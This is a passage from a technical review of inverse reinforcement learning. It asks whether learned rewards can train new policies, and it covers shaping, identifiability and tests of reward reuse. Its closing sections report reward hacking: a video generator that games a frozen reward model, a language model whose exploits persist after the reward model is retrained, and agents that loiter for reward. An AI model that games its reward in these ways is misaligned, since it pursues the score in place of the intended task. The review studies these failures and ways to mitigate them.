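M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · E[ M(s′, a′) ]

The reward is the length of the vector M(s, a). Azad and colleagues interpret it as a count of how often the expert visits the state-action pair (s, a), but leave a theoretical justification for future work. The interpretation is loose, because M describes what comes after a pair rather than how often the expert reaches it.

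A reward network trained only on expert data could give almost any score to other states and actions. SR-Reward therefore also trains on copies of the expert's states and actions with random noise added. The target for each copy is the original reward multiplied by exp(−d/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original in feature space. At σ = 0.3, the setting for the robot-hand tasks, the target is about a third of the original reward at distance 0.1 and under 4% at distance 0.3.

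In a task where a robot hand relocates an object, distorted expert trajectories scored almost as well as clean ones when the reward was learned without the noisy copies, but scores fell sharply with distortion when the copies were included. The benefit for trained policies was larger on harder tasks.

The method loses information about the mistakes that learners make. Noisy copies of good driving include a car slightly out of its lane but not a car in a ditch, so nothing keeps the reward low in the ditch, where a new policy with random parameters may soon end up. SR-Reward also assumes expert-quality demonstrations, because training gives good and bad ones equal weight.

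### Making retraining faster

Even a correct reward can be slow to train on. Ni and colleagues show how a learned reward can guide exploration without changing the task. In their test, a point starts in one corner of a square room. Reaching the opposite corner earns 1, and either of the other two corners earns 0.1. SAC always settled for a 0.1 corner. Ni and colleagues then took a reward r learned for covering the room evenly and added

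λ(γ·r(s′) − r(s))

to the task reward, where λ sets its strength. This is potential-based shaping with the learned reward as the potential, so even a badly wrong r would leave the best policy unchanged. With f-IRL's reward, SAC reached higher task returns over a wide range of settings.

Sapora and colleagues search for a good potential directly. Their full method, EvIL, first runs IRL++ and freezes its reward. It then improves a potential network Φ by trial and error:

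1. Make 64 copies of Φ, each with different random noise added to its parameters.
2. For each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward plus the shaping from that copy.
3. Record the policy's learned return after every update, and add up the results.
4. Move Φ's parameters towards the noise that led to high totals and away from the noise that led to low ones.
5. Repeat for 300 generations. (An appendix lists 600.)

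The total in step 3 is the area under the training curve, so it is higher when a policy improves earlier. Suppose two policies are each evaluated ten times. If one policy's return jumps from 0 to 100 at the second evaluation and the other's does at the eighth, their totals are 900 and 300. Evolution uses only these totals, so it doesn't require differentiating through an entire training run.

EvIL's last-step correction prevents a potential from getting a high total just by adding reward. But the totals still measure return under the learned reward, so if the frozen reward favours an exploit, good shaping will help new policies find it sooner.

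The evolved shaping produced large gains on the four simulated robots. Policies retrained with it learned faster on all four than policies without it, and matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues also tried the expert's critic as the potential, which requires information an IRL method wouldn't normally have. The critic helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three. They suggest that it is accurate mainly in states the expert visits, while a new policy needs guidance most in the states it passes through early on.

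They then tested transfer on Hopper, Walker and Ant. In one test, the environment replaced 5% of the policy's actions with random ones. In the other, they retrained on ten variants of each robot with different limb sizes and joint ranges. In both tests, EvIL did better than IRL++ without shaping, which did better than behavioural cloning. The shaping improved final performance as well as speed, even though they had evolved it in the original environment. The comparison doesn't include the baseline's reward, so it can't show how much IRL++'s own changes help with transfer.

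Retraining takes an enormous amount of compute here, because 300 generations of 64 copies require 19,200 new policies. On Hopper and Walker, each policy trained for the first 20% of a normal run, so the total is the equivalent of 3,840 full runs. If a full run takes 50 million steps, as it did for the expert, that is 192 billion steps. By the listed settings, the IRL loop itself takes about 50 million steps per policy.

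Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that evolving the shaping in the real world would probably use more resources than it saved. They recommend it where a reasonably accurate simulator exists that takes few resources to run, for example to prepare a driving reward in simulation before training a real car. The shaping then has to work on the road despite the differences between the road and the simulator.

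### Limiting each change to the reward

PIRO, a 2025 method from Chen and colleagues, limits how much each update changes the reward. The update maximises the gap between the expert's and the current policy's returns, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

The penalty that PIRO's theoretical guarantee requires is far too strong to use. With 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a coefficient of about 2.7 billion. PIRO therefore adjusts the coefficient during training. In the MuJoCo experiments, the target size for a reward change was 0.5. The coefficient grew by half if a change exceeded 0.75 and shrank by a third if it fell below 0.33.

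This penalty may not explain PIRO's strong in-loop scores. The listed settings use one gradient step on the reward per round. If that step starts from the old reward, the reward hasn't changed yet when the gradient is computed, so the penalty has no effect on the step. Other parts of the training setup may account for the stability.

The evidence for reusing PIRO's reward is also thin. Chen and colleagues learned a reward for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, then added random wind and trained a policy on that reward. They show the results in image sequences and describe the policy as generally robust, with some failures. They don't compare it with a policy trained on the true reward in the same wind, so the failures could be due to the learned reward or to the harder task.

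PIRO is also slow. Chen and colleagues measured 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 16 to 85 for f-IRL and 3 to 14 for GAIL, although the amount of work in an iteration may differ between methods.

### Which remedies have been compared

Only a few experiments compare remedies by training new policies on the frozen rewards. Sapora and colleagues compared IRL++ with and without shaping this way. The earlier retraining studies compared f-IRL with MaxEnt IRL, BC-IRL with f-IRL and two other methods, and frozen motion models with frozen discriminators. Neither PIRO nor SR-Reward has been compared with another learned reward in this way, and the individual parts of IRL++ have been evaluated only by the correlations on Ant.

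None of these studies compares IRL++ with f-IRL, and their published results don't show which is better because IRL++ used PPO with 100 demonstrations, while f-IRL used SAC with one. A direct comparison should also include GAIL with restarts as the only change. If new policies trained on this GAIL variant's reward did nearly as well as those trained on IRL++'s, most practitioners could fix their existing adversarial code with a few extra lines.

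## Does a failed retraining show that no reward was learned?

A failed retraining does not on its own show that no reward was learned, because a new policy can fail on a good reward if the optimiser is too weak. A new policy can also succeed on a reward that only restates which actions the expert took. How to interpret a retraining result depends on what changed between the original training loop and the new run.

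### Three positions

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward. In their view, the reward at most gave "a helpful inductive bias during training", meaning that it steered the search towards good policies. Ni and colleagues build a similar standard into their definition of a stationary reward.

Ho and Ermon treat the cost function as a means to an end, and ask why one should learn it at all if the aim is to act like the expert. They frame imitation as an optimisation problem with one constraint for each state-action pair, which requires the learner to visit that pair as often as the expert does. The costs are the multipliers on these constraints. If the learner brakes more often than the expert, the cost of braking rises until the learner brakes less. The algorithm uses the costs to reach the solution and can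 then discard them.

Both views allow that a method can produce a good policy without a reusable reward. They differ mostly on what a paper can fairly claim to have learned.

A middle view is that the reward is real but holds only near the behaviour it was fitted to. Finn and colleagues came close to this view when they advised discarding the cost functions learned in their robot tasks. It also has some theoretical support. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with an entropy bonus and fixed dynamics and start states, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on behaviour that has zero probability for the expert. An expert trained with an entropy bonus sometimes takes every available action, so in principle only the reward in unreachable states is left undetermined, but a finite set of demonstrations leaves far more of the reward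 undetermined.

The middle view fits rewards with coverage gaps, such as the X-shaped ridge in the point task. The strict view is right when the discriminator is flat, because a flat discriminator leaves nothing to reuse, even on the expert's own roads.

### Good rewards that fail

Taken literally, the strict view also excludes some true rewards. In Szot and colleagues' obstacle task, a reward given only for reaching the goal defined the task exactly, but training a new policy on it failed.

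Ni and colleagues' definition avoids this problem if training "until convergence" means finding the true optimum. But no experiment on a walking robot can guarantee finding it, so a failed run is evidence against the reward rather than proof. Comparing learned returns strengthens the evidence, as does computing the policy directly, which McKinney and colleagues did in their grids.

The shipping study shows that how good a learned reward looks can depend heavily on the optimiser. *Does Latent Context Help?* also used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a simple linear reward. When a planner computed routes from this reward, they deviated from the real ones by at most 45.6 km on average, compared with 947 km when it used AIRL's reward. Training new PPO agents reversed the ranking. Agents trained on AIRL's reward reached 59% of destinations, while those trained on the linear reward peaked at 38.5%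 and then fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas.

The loitering is due partly to the optimiser and partly to a flaw in the reward, which gives ships credit for waiting. In the six examples plotted, even the planned routes followed the right corridor but didn't end at the destination. But a researcher who used only the planner would have preferred a different reward than a researcher who used only PPO.

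### A reward that passes by copying

The opposite problem is a reward that passes without containing anything about the expert's goal. Take the reward

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

which is what basic AIRL learns at its optimum. Train a new policy π on it with an entropy bonus of weight 1. At each step the policy receives log π_E(a | s) from the reward and −log π(a | s) from the bonus. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the total in state s is

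Σ π(a | s) · log( π_E(a | s) / π(a | s) )

This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, so it is zero when they match and negative otherwise. No policy can therefore get a total above zero from any state, and the expert's policy gets zero from every state. The soft value V(s) is the best achievable total from state s, including the bonus, so here it is zero everywhere.

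The best policy under an entropy bonus of weight 1 is

π\*(a | s) = exp( r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s) )

With V = 0 this reduces to exp(log π_E(a | s)) = π_E(a | s), so retraining recovers the expert's policy exactly. In the driving example, the expert keeps its lane 98% of the time, brakes 1% of the time and swerves 1% of the time. A policy that picks the three actions equally often loses 1.98 per step, and training removes that loss.

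The derivation does not depend on the environment's dynamics, so the best policy under this reward also copies the expert's old actions in any other environment. Fu and colleagues found this transfer failure with state-action rewards.

A reward that passes a same-environment retraining test can be obtained without inverse reinforcement learning, by cloning the expert's policy and using the logarithm of the cloned policy as the reward. If passing that test were enough to show that a reward was learned, behavioural cloning would count as reward learning.

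Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result that shows what is missing. With a bonus of weight λ, every reward that makes π_E optimal has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the soft value under that reward. Setting v to zero gives the copying reward. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward has 64 entries, but the expert's policy fixes only 48 independent numbers. The other 16 are the values of v, one per state, and the policy contains no information about them.

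The choice of v doesn't affect the best policy in the original environment, but it matters a great deal once the environment changes, because v describes how good it is to be in each state. Using a copying reward amounts to assuming that the expert doesn't care where its actions lead. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

### How empty is the copying reward?

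Language models are a partial exception. If a whole answer counts as one action, there is no next state, so the term with v(s′) disappears. The remaining v(s) is a constant for each prompt and can't affect which answer is best. *IR³* relies on this to recover a reward from the ratio between a trained model's probabilities and a baseline model's. If the trained model was optimal under a penalty for diverging from the baseline, that ratio determines its reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

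Robot control has next states, but a log-probability reward can still be useful there. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) clones the expert and uses

r(s, a) = α( log π(a | s) − log p(a | s) )

where π is the clone and p picks actions uniformly at random. The cloned network reverts to p in states far from the demonstrations, which makes the reward zero there. With α = 1 and the driving probabilities above, keeping the lane on a familiar road earns 1.08, while braking or swerving costs 3.51. On an unfamiliar road every action earns 0.

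If retraining penalises departures from p with the same weight α, the best policy is the clone. With a weaker penalty, familiar states become worth more than unfamiliar ones, so the best policy does more than copy the expert's action in each state. A car that has strayed, for example, gains by driving back.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used a fixed reward of this type to improve π-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. The method reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated manipulation tasks and outperformed reinforcement learning with sparse task rewards. The small policy they trained started as the clone, so this wasn't retraining from scratch. Episodes also ended when the simulator signaled success, so the learned reward wasn't the only source of information about the task.

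The extra guidance in this reward comes from scoring unfamiliar states as zero. This is a sensible assumption, but the demonstrations don't establish it, and it would be wrong wherever a better route runs through unfamiliar states.

### What each test supports

Retraining tests can be ordered so that each one changes something else that the reward might depend on. The last column assumes that the expert's action probabilities are known exactly.

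| Test | What a pass supports | Does log π_E pass? |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop score | The method produced a good policy for this environment | Doesn't test the frozen reward |
| New random seed | The frozen reward can reproduce the behaviour without the loop's history | Yes |
| New algorithm or network | The result doesn't depend on one optimiser | Only with a matching entropy bonus |
| New start states | The reward gives guidance away from the demonstrated paths | Yes, if copying the expert works there |
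| New dynamics | The reward captures some of the expert's goal, at least for changes of this kind | Only if the old actions still work |

Retraining with a different algorithm is a harder test than it looks, because algorithms differ in their entropy bonuses. Suppose the expert takes the motorway on 60% of days and the river road on 40%. The motorway requires ten lane choices, which the expert makes evenly between two lanes, while the river road has only one lane. Without a bonus or discounting, a reward of log π_E totals −7.4 on the motorway and −0.9 on the river road, so a new policy always takes the river road, the expert's less common route. With a bonus of weight 1, the bonus cancels the penalty for each lane choice, and the 60–40 split returns.

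*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) tested its learned reward by training separate agents on it with PPO or DQN, a method that learns the value of each action. In poker, it then played these DQN agents against DQN agents trained on the game's payoff.

With new start states, a learned copy of log π_E does worse than the table suggests, because the clone's probabilities are unreliable where it has no data. In a related test with new goals, from the shipping study, agents trained on the state-only part of the original AIRL formulation reached 81% of new destinations, compared with 59% for agents trained on the discriminator's raw score.

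A reward's failure on a harder test is ambiguous unless the reward passed the easier ones, which is why the pouring and disabled-ant results were difficult to interpret. But a reward can fail an easier test and still pass a harder one. The policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward almost never reached a destination, while new agents trained on that reward reached most of them.

Even if a learned reward passes the last test, that result covers only the changes tested. Cao and colleagues' results favour observing the expert in more than one setting to identify its actual reward. They prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

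### When the in-loop score is enough

In-loop evaluation is the right test when only the policy will be used, and in the same environment where it trained. A factory that needs an arm to place dishes in one rack won't use the reward after training. Retraining would cost more, and the factory doesn't need to know whether the reward can train a new policy.

Evaluating the policy trained alongside the reward is the wrong test when someone will use the reward again. A team that expects to switch to a stronger optimiser should at least retrain with a different algorithm, and for longer than the original training, because a stronger optimiser may find exploits that the old one missed. A team that plans to change the robot's body needs to test retraining on the changed body.

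Inspecting a learned reward to find out what the expert was trying to achieve takes more than a passed test in the original environment, because a list of the expert's habits would pass too. Cao and colleagues compare this to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that a model of people's current decision rules can't predict their behaviour under a new government policy, because the rules change with the policy. Auditing a trained language model is easier, because the auditor may only want to know which kinds of answer training made more likely.

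Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even unlimited data can leave several rewards equally plausible, and whether this matters depends on the downstream task.

### Should the reward be learned separately from the policy?

If the loop damages the reward, one answer is to learn the reward without a policy. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue for this on safety grounds in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They say that when a method learns a safety objective and a policy together, developers can't move the objective to a new model or correct it without retraining, a problem they call "Alignment Waste". They propose learning a reward from expert data alone, then repeatedly attacking it with automated tests, having people review the flaws, and patching it.

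This is a research agenda, illustrated with a toy example in which a patch corrects a reward that wrongly scores a region outside the expert data. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that the most expressive models are hard to edit without damaging what they have already learned. The coverage problem also recurs here because, without negative examples, behaviour outside the expert data is only implicitly treated as bad.

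Separation can also save time. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* took 0.43 hours on its smallest maze, including training the cloned policy it starts from, compared with 1.38 hours for the fastest competing method. But a clone determines the value of each action only up to an unknown offset for each state, much like Cao and colleagues' v. The method fills in these offsets by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value to zero after an episode ends. So the part of the reward that the clone doesn't determine depends more on these two rules than on the expert's data.

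Leaving out the offsets made results worse on every task tested. In theory, this only adds potential-based shaping to the reward, so the offsets may help by making the reward easier to train on or by correcting it at the ends of episodes.

The main objection to separating the reward from the policy is that a policy can exploit any fixed reward. *CoRe* (2026) shows this with a video generator trained on a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe updating the reward with the policy as a direct remedy, because it keeps the reward's training data close to the policy's current behavior.

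Updating the reward model can also fail. Wang and colleagues warn that the reward and the policy can settle on shared shortcuts unless outside information, such as human preferences, corrects them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the reward model learns from an observed reward that includes a bonus for hacking, so it would learn the bonus if it kept updating. Freezing the model early worked in settings where the early data already captured the true reward, but led to collapse in others.

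New training examples may not repair a reward model either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on exploits a language model had found, and the exploitation continued. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding explicit penalties during policy training worked better, although this method can penalise an exploit only after it appears.

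The evidence supports updating a reward during training when the corrections come from a reliable outside source. It doesn't show that the final reward will be useful for training another policy, which may need its own corrections. This is a modest problem in imitation learning, because the demonstrations remain available and anyone can rerun the loop with more computation. With human preferences, another run may need thousands of new judgments, so a reward that still works after it is frozen is much more valuable.
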